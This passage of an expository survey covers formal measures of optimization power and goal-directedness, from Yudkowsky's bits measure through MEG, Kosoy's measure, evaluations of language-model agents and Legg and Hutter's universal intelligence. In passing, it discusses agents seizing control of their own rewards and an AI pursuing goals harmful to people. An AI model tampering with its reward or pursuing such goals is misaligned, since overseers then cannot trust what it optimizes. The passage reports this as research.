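Several researchers have tried to make the score reflect strength of preference. The main difficulty is that the score shouldn't depend on a utility function's zero and unit, which are arbitrary. In 2012, Altair tentatively proposed dividing the change in expected utility by the size of expected utility. By this measure, going from 10 to 20 is a 100 percent improvement. But adding 100 to every utility, which doesn't change anyone's preferences, makes the same improvement go from 110 to 120, or about 9 percent. Altair wondered whether utility has a natural zero, at the point where an agent has no resources and can't do anything.

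The researcher John Wentworth found a way to translate utilities into probabilities, so that maximizing expected utility is the same as minimizing a description's length in bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out that each extra bit is then just an extra unit of utility, so doubling all the utilities doubles the number of bits.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel tried measuring every utility from the worst outcome. Instead of the default probability of doing at least this well, they used the share of default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least this good. With utilities of 0, 3 and 4, the best outcome provides 4/7 of the total, so it scores 0.81 bits. They rejected this measure because it depends too much on the worst outcome, even if that outcome can't happen. If someone adds an impossible outcome with a utility of −1,000, the best outcome's score rises to 1.58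 bits. This is almost exactly the score it gets from default probability alone, so the sizes of the original utilities barely affect it.

### Six conditions

Later in 2023, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel wrote down what they wanted from such a score. They hoped to do for optimization what Claude Shannon had done for information, which was a vague idea until he showed how to measure it in bits. They listed six formal conditions:

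- Small changes in the probabilities or utilities should never make the score jump.
- The unit of utility should make no difference.
- The zero of utility should make no difference.
- An action that leaves expected utility at its default level should score zero.
- An action with higher expected utility should score higher.
- If an agent picks between two actions at random, its score should be the average of their scores, weighted by the chance of each.

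Yudkowsky's score meets the second, third and sixth conditions but fails the others. In the table above, the default scores 0.72 bits instead of zero, and the gamble outscores an action with higher expected utility. The score can also jump when utilities change gradually. If the utility of the middle outcome rises from 3 to 4, the best outcome scores 1.58 bits until the two tie, then drops to 0.58.

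The two researchers proved that a score meets all six conditions only if it has the form

score = (agent's expected utility − default expected utility) / unit,

where the unit is an amount of utility that can depend on the default distribution and the utility function, but not on what the agent does. One possible unit is the gap between the best and worst outcomes. With utilities of 0, 3 and 4, the certain middle outcome then scores 0.17 and the gamble scores −0.08.

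The proof starts from the last condition, which implies that an agent's score is an average of numbers attached to the outcomes. Because higher expected utility has to mean a higher score, those numbers must rank all gambles as the original utilities do. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that two utility functions that rank all gambles alike can differ only in their zero and unit. The fourth condition sets the zero at the default, so only the unit is left to choose.

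Whatever the unit, the score ranks an agent's possible actions in the same order as expected utility, so it adds little to expected utility. A commenter on the earlier post had suggested counting how many standard deviations of utility an agent gains over the default, which is one choice of unit. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel allowed that some subtler choice might be interesting, but they took the result as moderately strong evidence that a useful measure would have to break at least one of the conditions.

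One reader thought the fifth condition was the mistake. Someone who wants as much income as possible might make more money from a menial job than from robbing a person at gunpoint and getting away with it. Yet the robbery might be harder and so take more optimization power. Someone replied, suggesting that we may only want to give credit for useful optimization. If robbery pays badly and the robber doesn't enjoy it, its difficulty isn't very impressive. They disagreed about whether the score should measure how difficult a result is to achieve or how desirable it is.

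### Garrabrant's measure

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant suggested giving up the sixth condition. He defines an action's disturbance as how far it shifts the probabilities of the outcomes from their default values, for better or worse. An agent's score is the smallest disturbance that could have produced an expected utility at least as high as the agent's, so any disturbance beyond that minimum doesn't count.

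MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel measured disturbance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

D(p‖p′) = Σ p(x) log₂(p(x) / p′(x)).

Here p is the default distribution, and the score is the lowest value of D over all distributions p′ with an expected utility at least as high as the agent's. In the example with utilities of 0, 3 and 4, an agent that always gets the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3. Of the distributions that do at least as well, the one closest to the default gives the worst, middle and best outcomes probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. The agent's score is this distribution's divergence from the default, which is 0.14 bits.

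An action that lowers expected utility gets a negative score, equal in size to the smallest disturbance that would reverse that loss. The gamble scores −0.02 bits. With utilities of 0, 1 and 4, the certain outcome scores −0.36 and the gamble 0.03. The measure therefore ranks the actions in the same order as expected utility does, and it meets the first five conditions.

However, the score for a mixture of actions is no longer the average of their scores. Suppose a task succeeds half the time by default. Raising the chance to 75 percent scores 0.21 bits. An agent that does this half the time and otherwise does nothing succeeds 62.5 percent of the time, but it scores 0.05 bits rather than the average, 0.10. An evaluator therefore cannot get the agent's score by scoring individual outcomes and averaging them, which Yudkowsky's measure allows.

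The choice of divergence also means that an agent that guarantees the best outcome gets an infinite score, even if that outcome had a 90 percent chance of happening anyway. Swapping p and p′ in the formula would avoid this, and a guaranteed best outcome would then score the same number of bits as it does on Yudkowsky's measure. Garrabrant's idea works with other definitions of disturbance too, so the evaluator also has to choose a definition.

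### Can an ordering be enough?

Altair thinks that the search for a measure based on utilities mixes up two subjects. In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, he argued that optimization is just movement up an ordering, and that only agents need utility functions, because they have to choose between actions with uncertain results. Natural selection makes no such choices, since mutations arise at random and some of the organisms that carry them die.

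Altair was working with systems whose future is determined by their present state, so he never had to compare gambles. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* argues that a purely ordinal approach is therefore of limited use, because the results of most interesting systems are uncertain in practice. An ordering is still enough to compare two agents when one is at least as likely as the other to reach each level or better. In many other cases, it doesn't determine which agent did better.

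An evaluator could get around this by using a default distribution to convert each state's position in the ordering into bits, and adding up the bits over time. But the best agent would then be the one with the highest expected total, which is the same as maximizing a reward. The post's author doubted that the ordinal approach adds much if evaluators have to convert it into reward maximization to use it. Altair suggested, as a possible solution, looking for conditions under which an ordering of states also determines an ordering of whole histories, so that nobody has to assign numbers to the states.

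## Judging an agent by its own preferences

An evaluator who doesn't want to impose a ranking can try to score each agent by the agent's own ranking of outcomes. This avoids penalizing an agent for wanting something unusual. For example, a chess player who deliberately loses to a six-year-old looks incompetent to an evaluator who ranks winning first, but not to one who knows the player wanted to lose.

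The agent's own ordering matters most when its goals conflict with ours. A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* observed that an AI with harmful goals would get a low score by a human ordering, because it wouldn't be very good at giving people what they value. But anyone worried about such an AI needs to know how good it is at getting what it wants. An agent's own ordering also helps predict what it will do. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky explains that if he thinks someone is very intelligent and he knows something about their preferences, he expects outcomes that rank high by those preferences.

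### Inferring preferences from behavior

Evaluators usually have to infer an agent's preferences from its behavior, often the same behavior they want to score. In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, someone described a ball that rolls down a hill and gets stuck in a large, medium, or small hole. It ends up in the large hole twice as often as in the medium one, and ten times as often as in the small one. The commenter noted that if we treat these frequencies as the ball's preferences, it is circular to measure how well the ball satisfies them.

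The ball is bound to score well if we rank the three holes by how often it lands in each. If the holes are equally likely by default, the ball averages 1.17 bits, compared with 0.72 for an agent that makes no difference. If the frequencies of the most and least common holes were swapped, the ball would still average 1.17 bits, because we would reverse the ranking too.

Every outcome comes first in some preference ordering. If we assign a rock a preference for staying where it is, it gets the highest possible score by staying there. Yudkowsky raised the same problem with coin flips. If 30 flips produce a random-looking string of heads and tails, how do we know that no mind wanted exactly that string? If one did, the result scores 30 bits by that mind's preferences.

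One reader of *How to measure optimisation power* suggested scoring an agent against every possible goal and keeping the highest score, but saw that everyone's goal would then be to obey the laws of physics, and everyone would succeed perfectly. Another reader, commenting on *Measuring Optimization Power*, asked whether the principle of least action is infinitely intelligent. According to this principle, moving objects follow the paths that minimize a quantity called the action. The reader couldn't predict the paths of several orbiting bodies, but always found that the real paths had a smaller action than any the reader could think of, just as Kasparov's chess moves were better than the reader's own.

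Even a genuine preference can produce a strange score. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined someone who is perfectly happy watching television at home all the time, and was reluctant to credit this person with much optimization power. This person ranks nearly every other possible state of the world lower, so an evaluator who counts states will give them an enormous score for watching television. Measuring against a default distribution can fix this. If the person had a nine-in-ten chance of spending the evening that way regardless, doing so earns only 0.15 bits. But the person might also be a brilliant engineer, and a score based on this ordering would not reflect that ability.

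### The photon maximizer

When someone forces Yudkowsky's world-saving switch to "saved", the second law of thermodynamics requires one bit of entropy to go somewhere else, for instance into a photon of waste heat. Yudkowsky remarked that we care a great deal about the switch and not at all about the photon. If we cared equally about everything, every improvement would come with an equal loss, and optimization would be impossible.

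In 2008, a reader named Ben Jones asked whether some other mind would notice only the photon and think "photon maximiser accidentally hits switch". Both accounts fit what happened. Jones also asked whether this affects attempts to measure impressiveness or efficiency impartially.

### When is a goal worth stating?

Yudkowsky addressed the problem of the coin by asking whether attributing a goal shortens the description of events. He borrowed the idea from minimum message length, a version of Occam's razor that compares explanations by the total number of bits needed to state the explanation and whatever it leaves unexplained. Stating what a mind wants and how powerful it is should shorten the rest of the description by more bits than the statement itself takes. Listing the coin's 30 flips takes 30 bits. Stating that the coin wanted that exact string takes at least as many, because the statement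 has to include the string, so attributing the goal saves nothing.

The drive to the airport is different. Listing its ten turns takes 15.8 bits. Suppose it takes 40 bits to say that the driver knows the way and wants to reach the airport on time, and a listener with a map can work out every turn from that. For a single drive, listing the turns is shorter. For three drives from different parts of the city, the turns take about 48 bits, so stating the goal is shorter. Over a hundred drives, stating the goal saves more than 1,500 bits. Yudkowsky acknowledged in the comments that for one problem, naming the goal may be hardly any shorter than giving the output.

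He added a second condition, that there is no better description that leaves out goals. If a coin always lands heads, we can say so without adding that it wants to. The same goes for the rock. Goals are most useful when we can't predict a system's individual steps but can predict where it will end up, even if something gets in its way. A driver who finds a road closed will take another road and still reach the airport.

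With more observations, message length can also distinguish the two accounts of the switch. Forcing the switch to either position releases a photon, so a desire for photons doesn't predict which position the person will choose. Suppose the person sets 20 such switches, each wired differently, and saves the world every time. A desire to save the world predicts all 20 positions, which shortens the message by 20 bits, minus the bits needed to state the goal, while a desire for photons doesn't shorten it at all. With only one switch, there is one bit to explain, which is too little to justify stating either goal.

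Yudkowsky's test still depends on the observer. An evaluator who recorded only photons would never notice the pattern in the switches. Yudkowsky also pointed out that a sufficiently powerful mind might not need to attribute goals to humans, because it could predict our brains like the moving parts of a machine.

### Agents and devices

The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this way of predicting a system the intentional stance. We treat the system as a rational agent and ask what it would do, given its beliefs and desires. In the physical stance, by contrast, we predict its behavior from its physical makeup and the laws of physics. Dennett argues that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it.

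*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares the two stances using Dennett's examples. Newton's laws are more useful for describing a falling stone than saying it "wants" to reach the ground, which doesn't explain why it falls in a curve. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat the room when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple. The neural network that picks moves for the Go program AlphaGo is much easier to describe as trying to win than as a long list of numerical weights.

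Orseau and his co-authors turned this comparison into a probability. A device is a rule for turning inputs into outputs, whereas an agent has a goal and mostly chooses actions that serve it. If both explanations start out equally likely, then

P(agent | behavior) = A / (A + D),

where A is the probability of the observed behavior averaged over the possible agents, and D is the same average for the possible devices. If A is 1 in 1,000 and D is 1 in 9,000, the system has a 90 percent chance of being an agent.

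The test used a triangle moving around a grid that contained red, green, blue and magenta balloons. Each possible goal was to reach one of the four balloons. The possible devices chose each move based on their previous move and whatever was in front of them, which allows about 10¹⁴ different rules, including one for following walls. Depending on the path, either the agents or the devices fitted better. A system could change its goal partway and still count as an agent if it rarely did so. But a triangle whose goal was to reach an empty corner would match none of the goals on the list.

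An evaluator can avoid such a short list by considering every goal and device that a computer program can describe, with more weight on shorter programs (the choice of programming language affects which ones are short). The problem is that a device could contain a program that works out the best actions for any goal, so describing an agent as a device lengthens the description by at most the length of that program. Penalizing slow programs makes such devices less plausible, but Orseau and colleagues warn that everything may then look like an agent, because the computation agents use for planning isn't penalized. They suggest compensating by, for example, doubling the penalty for a goal's length, though the evaluator has to decide whether that is the right amount.

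### Preferences or competence?

Inverse reinforcement learning is the search for a reward that explains an agent's behavior. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell wrote one of the first papers on it in 2000. Some solutions are degenerate. For example, if the reward is zero everywhere, every behavior maximizes it. According to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), Ng and Russell looked for the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes a reward of zero everywhere, but it assumes that the agent is good at getting what it wants.

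Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption. They represent a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The observed behavior is the policy

π = p(R).

For any reward function at all, some planner turns it into the observed policy. Behavior alone therefore doesn't rule out any preferences. In particular, three odd explanations always fit:

- The person has no preferences, and the planner produces this behavior whatever the reward.
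- The person gets a reward for doing exactly what they do, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person gets a penalty for doing exactly what they do, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Occam's razor doesn't exclude these three odd explanations. If the complexity of an explanation is the length of the shortest program that describes it, all three are close to the simplest possible, because they require little more than a description of the behavior. A realistic explanation would need a lot of detail about human biases. For instance, people will pay more for goods after seeing an irrelevant high number, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, without a formal proof, that realistic explanations are therefore more complex than the odd ones.

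They also show that reversing both the planner and the reward function adds almost nothing to the message length. Suppose someone loses every game of chess. The player might want to win but always choose the worst move, or want to lose and always choose the best move for losing. Both explanations predict the same moves and are about equally simple, so we can't use message length to choose between them. But the choice determines whether we judge the player to be doing as badly as possible or as well as possible.

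If an agent always acts optimally, we can determine its reward function, apart from the zero point and unit of measurement, by observing it in enough different environments. If we don't know how rational the agent is, we also need what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which concern what the agent is likely to want or what counts as rational. They think shared assumptions explain why people often agree about each other's preferences. But the agreement is imperfect. In one study they cite, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behavior, so an account of someone's preferences also reflects the assumptions of whoever wrote it.

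Beliefs cause a similar difficulty, even when an evaluator knows what an agent wants and assumes that it acts optimally. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a medical AI that has learned exactly how well two treatments work. Treatment A succeeds 40 percent of the time and treatment B 60 percent. The AI will now treat patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure, which affects the disease. Two theories of the disease fit everything observed so far:

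| | A succeeds | B succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients, both theories | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the drug, first theory | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the drug, second theory | 80% | 40% |

We can't tell from the AI's past behavior which theory it has learned. If it believes the second, it will choose treatment A for the new patients. An evaluator who believes the first might conclude that the AI is incompetent, or that it wants patients to stay ill. Bellot and colleagues worked out when past behavior is enough to rule out a future choice. In this example, it isn't enough to rule out either treatment.

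### Subtracting the cost of the goal

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed a measure of goal-directed intelligence that penalizes complicated goals. In simplified form, the score is

g = C(simplest policy that does at least as well) − C(U) − D(ζ₀‖ζ).

Here U is the utility function that the evaluator attributes to the agent, and C measures complexity in bits, taking computing time into account. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a standard set of beliefs, ζ₀, and the beliefs attributed to the agent, ζ. The evaluator chooses the utility function and beliefs that maximize g.

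Suppose it takes 500 bits to state the goal of winning at Go and another 1,000 to state the beliefs attributed to a Go program. If the simplest policy that wins as often has a complexity of 100,000 bits, the program scores 100,000 − 500 − 1,000 = 98,500. For a rock, the goal of staying put might take 10 bits to state, but the policy of doing nothing needs perhaps 3, so the rock scores below zero with this goal. Writing the rock's entire history into the goal wouldn't raise the score above zero, because the goal would then be at least as complex as the behavior it explains.

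If the evaluator fixes the utility function and the beliefs in advance, Kosoy's score is essentially Yudkowsky's optimization power with policies as the outcomes. Each extra bit of complexity halves a policy's default probability.

Kosoy's measure doesn't need a list of candidate goals, and an agent gets no credit for trivial ones. The evaluator still has to choose how to measure complexity and which beliefs are standard. The measure also assumes the agent is competent, since the evaluator always attributes the goal that makes the agent look most capable, so a chess player who loses every game would never count as trying to win.

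### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) develops another measure from Dennett's idea. This measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares how well a goal predicts an agent's actions with how well random guessing does.

In their example, a mouse has cheese on either its left or its right, and moves toward the cheese 80 percent of the time. A goal alone doesn't predict how an imperfect mouse will behave. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of success that a mouse could achieve. For each level, they take the policy that is as random as possible while still achieving it. When there is only one decision to make, this policy gives each action a probability proportional to

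exp(β × expected utility of the action).

The number β represents how reliably the mouse pursues the goal. At zero it moves at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always taking the best action. The measure uses whichever β predicts the agent best:

MEG = max over β of the average of [log p_β(action) − log(1/n)],

where p_β(action) is the predicted probability of the action that the agent takes and n is the number of actions available. If there are several decisions, the evaluator adds up their contributions.

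The best prediction for the mouse is an 80 percent chance of moving toward the cheese. With natural logarithms, MEG is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5) = 0.19, or about 0.28 bits. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, or 1 bit, and so does one that always avoids it, because β can be negative. A mouse that moves at random scores zero, as does any agent for a goal it can't affect. A rock with only one possible action scores zero for every goal.

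An evaluator who doesn't know the agent's goal can search a set of utility functions for the one with the highest MEG. The authors tried this in a small simulated world where an agent had to cross a grid without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes blew it toward the edge. As they made the agent act randomly more often, MEG fell almost to zero. They then made the task easier by enlarging the goal area, and measured agents that acted optimally:

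| Size of goal area (squares) | MEG for the actual reward | Highest MEG found for any goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

Larger goal areas gave lower scores for the actual reward, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. But the agent always headed for the nearest part of the goal area, so a goal that included only those squares predicted its behavior better. With four squares, this nearly doubled the score, although the agent had optimized the broader reward. (The search can miss the best goal, which is why the last column is lower than the middle one in the first row.)

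Rajcic and Søgaard consider this a general problem. It is hard to distinguish an agent that wants to win a tennis match from one that wants to win it within a certain time. A mouse that eats some cheese may want that piece, any cheese or just to stop being hungry. They also question whether MEG deals with every trivial case. If a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it goes, moving at random gets it there as well as any other behavior. Whether the mouse can affect the outcome depends on how the evaluator describes the outcome.

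MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends heavily on the choice of variables. If a goal can refer to the agent's own actions, and any utility function is allowed, every agent that behaves predictably gets the maximum score. They therefore advise against measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes. Leaving out the actions avoids this problem, but if the evaluator also leaves out whatever the agent cares about, the score will be misleadingly low.

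### Tests on language models

A low MEG score could mean that an agent doesn't want something or that it isn't good at getting it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by comparing what a model achieves with what it could achieve:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result).

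Suppose choosing blocks at random produces a 15 cm tower, and a model could build an 18 cm tower if it used all its abilities. If it builds a 17 cm tower, it scores 0.67.

In one task, models had to choose two blocks from a set of three to five and build the tallest possible tower. They could measure each block as often as they liked, but each measurement had a random error of about 10 percent. The researchers separately tested how accurately each model could estimate the height of a single block, then simulated the towers it would have built with the same accuracy in the main task. They tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks.

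Most models didn't make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close enough that their shortfall might have been due to chance. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and noted that it should probably measure them again, but didn't. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results but didn't eliminate its shortfall. The models ranked in a similar order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the scores reflect something stable about each model.

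Everitt and colleagues measured only how fully models pursued the goal in the prompt. They point out that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short or finish quickly, which conflicts with measuring blocks carefully. One measurement per block could be the right choice under a preference ordering that values speed. A model with a low score isn't fully pursuing the evaluator's goal, but it might still be doing well by its own preferences.

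Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, found behavior that the assigned goal didn't explain. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, a map of a grid and asked it to move to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When they removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 percent of runs. Seventy-five percent of its wrong moves were toward the key.

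An evaluator who considers only the goal square will count these moves as mistakes, while one who also considers a desire for keys could count them as successes. The researchers suspect that the model learned from text about games to associate keys with progress, and that this association sometimes competes with its instructions.

Arghal and colleagues also examined whether the model was acting on mistaken beliefs. They trained a separate network to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity, which it did with about 75 percent accuracy. On average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real map were correct on the reconstructed one, with a range of 37 to 88 percent depending on the size of the grid and the number of walls. Many apparent failures might therefore come from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. But it isn't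 clear that the model relies on this representation, because its moves didn't change when they altered the internal activity at any single layer they had used to reconstruct the map.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside a model can reveal its goals. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier given the networks' weights did no better than chance at telling which task each had learned. They think this is because many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. Their networks were much simpler than a language model, so this is only weak evidence about methods that study a single model's activity while it runs. They also argue that a goal can depend on facts outside the agent. For example, a mouse may be looking for cheese even if it represents the cheese only as something yellow.

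### What the evaluator still has to choose

All of these methods leave the evaluator some choice, but some leave less than others. Message length and Kosoy's measure replace the choice of a goal with a general preference for simple descriptions. When two goals predict different behavior, this preference matters less as observations accumulate. If one goal takes 20 bits more to state than the other, it becomes the better explanation once it shortens the description of the agent's behavior by more than 20 bits relative to the other.

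If an agent's goal is missing from the list of goals being considered, more observations can't add it. This limits MEG, the balloon experiment and the tests on language models, because the researchers choose the goals or the variables that goals can refer to. More observations also can't distinguish a chess player who is skilled at trying to lose from one who is trying to win but plays badly, because they make the same moves. To score either player by their own preferences, the evaluator first has to assume something about their competence.

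## Averaging over many goals: universal intelligence

An evaluator can set an agent many different goals and average the results, instead of working out what the agent wants. Legg and Hutter's measure, universal intelligence, covers every environment that a computer could simulate, each with its own goal. The averaging is meant to keep any single goal from deciding the score, but some environments count more than others, and someone has to choose the weights.

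### The formula term by term

The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ, V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the environment's complexity in bits.

An environment is computable if a program can calculate the probability of each observation and reward, given what has happened so far. A series of coin tosses qualifies, even though no program can predict the individual tosses. Legg and Hutter leave out incomputable environments because nobody could use a computer to test an agent in one.

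One example environment is a playground slide. In round k, an agent at the bottom can rest, for a reward of 2^(−k−4), or climb, for no reward. If it climbs, it slides back down in the next round and gets 2^(−k−1). An agent that always rests earns 1/16 in total, while one that climbs at every opportunity earns 1/3, so in this environment V is higher for an agent that plans ahead.

Legg and Hutter limit the total reward in each environment to 1, which keeps the scores finite. The limit also means that nobody has to choose a single date for comparing a steady agent with one that gives up early reward to get more later, because timing is part of each environment, which can offer its larger rewards early or late.

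The complexity K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes the environment μ. Each extra bit in that program halves the environment's weight. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. Perfect performance in the more complex environment therefore adds about a thousandth as much to the score as perfect performance in the simpler one.

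These weights favor agents that can handle many simple environments. Deep Blue earns high rewards at chess, but chess takes a fairly long program to describe, and Deep Blue can't do anything else. Legg and Hutter compare it with a program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards and usually repeats the best one. That program can exploit simple patterns in many environments, so they conclude that its universal intelligence is higher than Deep Blue's.

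AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment that fits what it has seen so far, gives more weight to simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI or calculate an agent's universal intelligence exactly, because no program can find the complexity of every environment.

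### Why the environment supplies the rewards

The average would be misleading if each agent were scored by its own utility function. Suppose one agent assigns a utility of 1 to every outcome, while another assigns 1 to winning at chess and 0 to everything else. The first agent would get a perfect score in every environment without doing anything. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2015) explains that the measure takes rewards from the environment because it would otherwise favor agents whose utility functions simply have high values.

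Legg and Hutter make a similar point about agents that control their own rewards. The perfect agent could give itself the maximum reward all the time, which they compare to a person taking drugs. They also needed a way to tell an agent its goal without assuming that it understands language. Rewards can do this, as when a trainer gives a dog treats for performing a trick. But a low score could then mean either that the agent couldn't do the task or that it never learned what the task was.

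Legg and Hutter list among the measure's virtues that universal intelligence "does not depend on any subjective criteria". But in the same list they admit that the relative intelligence of two agents can change with the choice of reference machine, the universal computer on which the evaluator measures program lengths. How serious this is depends on how much the weights affect the comparison.

### When every goal counts equally

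The simplest way to avoid favoring any goal would be to give them all the same weight. Consider again agent P, which always produces the same one of eight equally likely outcomes. There are 40,320 ways to rank eight outcomes, and P's outcome takes each place in 5,040 of them. Its average optimization power over all the rankings is therefore

(3 + 2 + 1.42 + 1 + 0.68 + 0.42 + 0.19 + 0) / 8 ≈ 1.09 bits.

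The same calculation applies to agent Q, which always produces a different outcome, and to an agent that picks outcomes at random. Every agent scores 1.09 bits, which is also the score of an agent that makes no difference.

Agents can get different scores only if some rankings count for more than others. Suppose we give half the weight to evaluator 1's ranking, which puts P's outcome first and Q's last, and spread the other half evenly over all the rankings. P scores 2.04 bits and Q scores 0.54. If we give the extra weight to the reverse of evaluator 1's ranking instead, the two scores swap.

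In *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, Hibbard (2008) proved a similar result for agents that act repeatedly and learn as they go. He considered environments that have a finite number of states and never repeat a state during a test. If all environments with the same number of states have equal weight, every agent's score is the average of the possible rewards. With rewards of 0 and 1, for instance, every agent scores 0.5.

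The proof pairs each environment that gives a reward of 1 for a particular action in a particular state with one that gives 0 for it and is otherwise identical. Since no state recurs, the agent can't have come across that reward before, so it behaves the same way in both environments until it reaches that state. Whatever action it takes, rewards of 0 and 1 are equally likely. The result is related to Wolpert and Macready's theorem about search algorithms, which also requires that the algorithm never try the same option twice.

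Hibbard argues that the physical universe satisfies the condition that states never recur, because the second law of thermodynamics prevents it from returning to exactly the same state. If all environments are weighted equally, the past gives no information about the future, so a sunrise every day so far would be no reason to expect one tomorrow. A useful measure therefore has to give more weight to environments in which agents can learn from experience.

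### How much the reference machine matters

Legg and Hutter give more weight to environments that short programs can describe, but a program's length depends on the language. Drawing a circle takes one line in a graphics language and many lines in a language that can only add and compare numbers. The choice of reference machine fixes the language, and so determines which environments count as simple.

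The choice of universal machine can change any one environment's complexity by only a limited amount. One universal machine can run another's programs with a translator, so switching machines lengthens each program by at most the length of the translator. If the translators in both directions are at most 10 bits long, no environment's complexity can change by more than 10 bits. But weights depend exponentially on complexity. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) calculates that, once the weights are scaled to add up to 1, a difference of c bits allows an environment's weight to change by a factor of up to 4^c, which is about a million for 10 bits.

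Hibbard showed that an evaluator can build a machine on which one environment almost entirely determines the score, even though the formula still covers every computable environment. The evaluator picks any environment, such as chess against a particular opponent, and makes the one-digit program "1" compute it. Every other environment's program has to start with a long string of zeros. The chosen environment then has a weight of 1/2, and if the string has more than ten zeros, all the others together have a weight of less than 0.001. An agent that always wins at chess and fails at everything else scores 0.5, while one that loses at chess and excels at everything else scores less than 0.001.

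### AIXI near the bottom

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses machines like this to show that even AIXI, supposedly the most intelligent agent possible, can score close to zero on the measure, which Hutter helped invent.

To rig the measure against AIXI, the evaluator finds out which action AIXI takes first. Suppose it presses the left button. The evaluator then defines an environment in which pressing left first leads to "hell", where the reward is 0 forever, and any other first action leads to "heaven", where the agent gets the maximum reward forever. The evaluator chooses a machine that gives this environment 99.9 percent of the weight. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts by pressing a different button scores at least 0.999, whatever it does afterward.

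AIXI does badly here because it predicts using the original machine, while the evaluator scores it using the rigged one. An AIXI built for the rigged machine would press a different button and get the top score. AIXI is therefore optimal only relative to a particular machine, which may not be the one its evaluator uses.

Switching machines does less harm in sequence prediction, where it adds only a limited number of errors, because a predictor that guesses wrong soon sees what actually comes next and can correct itself. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. In the heaven-and-hell environment, its first action is also irreversible, so it cannot recover from a wrong choice by learning.

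As a possible remedy, Legg and Veness (2011) suggest in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that agents could practice before the test on environments drawn from the evaluator's machine. They expect that very powerful agents such as AIXI would then score well on any machine. With practice, AIXI would discover where the left button leads. But it would be learning what the evaluator considers important, so the evaluator's weights would still determine what it has to be good at.

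### Doing nothing near the top

Leike and Hutter also proved the reverse. For any policy that a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, some machine makes that policy's score almost as high as any agent could get.

The proof uses an environment that behaves exactly like the original mixture of all environments as long as the agent does nothing, but gives 0 reward forever once the agent does anything else. Suppose that doing nothing would earn 0.3 on average under the original weights, and that the evaluator gives the punishing environment 100 times as much weight as the original mixture. Doing nothing still earns 0.3, because the two are indistinguishable to an agent that does nothing. Acting earns at most 1/101, or about 0.01, because only the original mixture, which has 1/101 of the total weight, can reward it. The best possible agent for this machine therefore does nothing too,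 as long as it expects to earn more than about 0.01 that way.

Leike and Hutter call such a set of weights a dogmatic prior, because the fear of hell makes an agent conform to an arbitrary ideology. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior might never find out that the fear is groundless. For example, it could keep following a rule that predicts only a third of bits correctly, even though guessing would get half right.

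They found another machine on which all policies tie if the test lasts a fixed number of rounds. Each program on this machine starts with a string of random bits that scramble the agent's choices, so that pressing left sometimes counts as pressing right. Averaged over all the strings, every policy produces the same results, so the score can't distinguish between agents, as with equal weights.

### Looking for a natural machine

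These machines are contrived, so an obvious reply is to use a sensible one. Legg and Hutter suggested limiting the reference machine's complexity. They expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to the scores of highly intelligent agents, and thought the ranking of simple agents wasn't very sensitive to the choice either.

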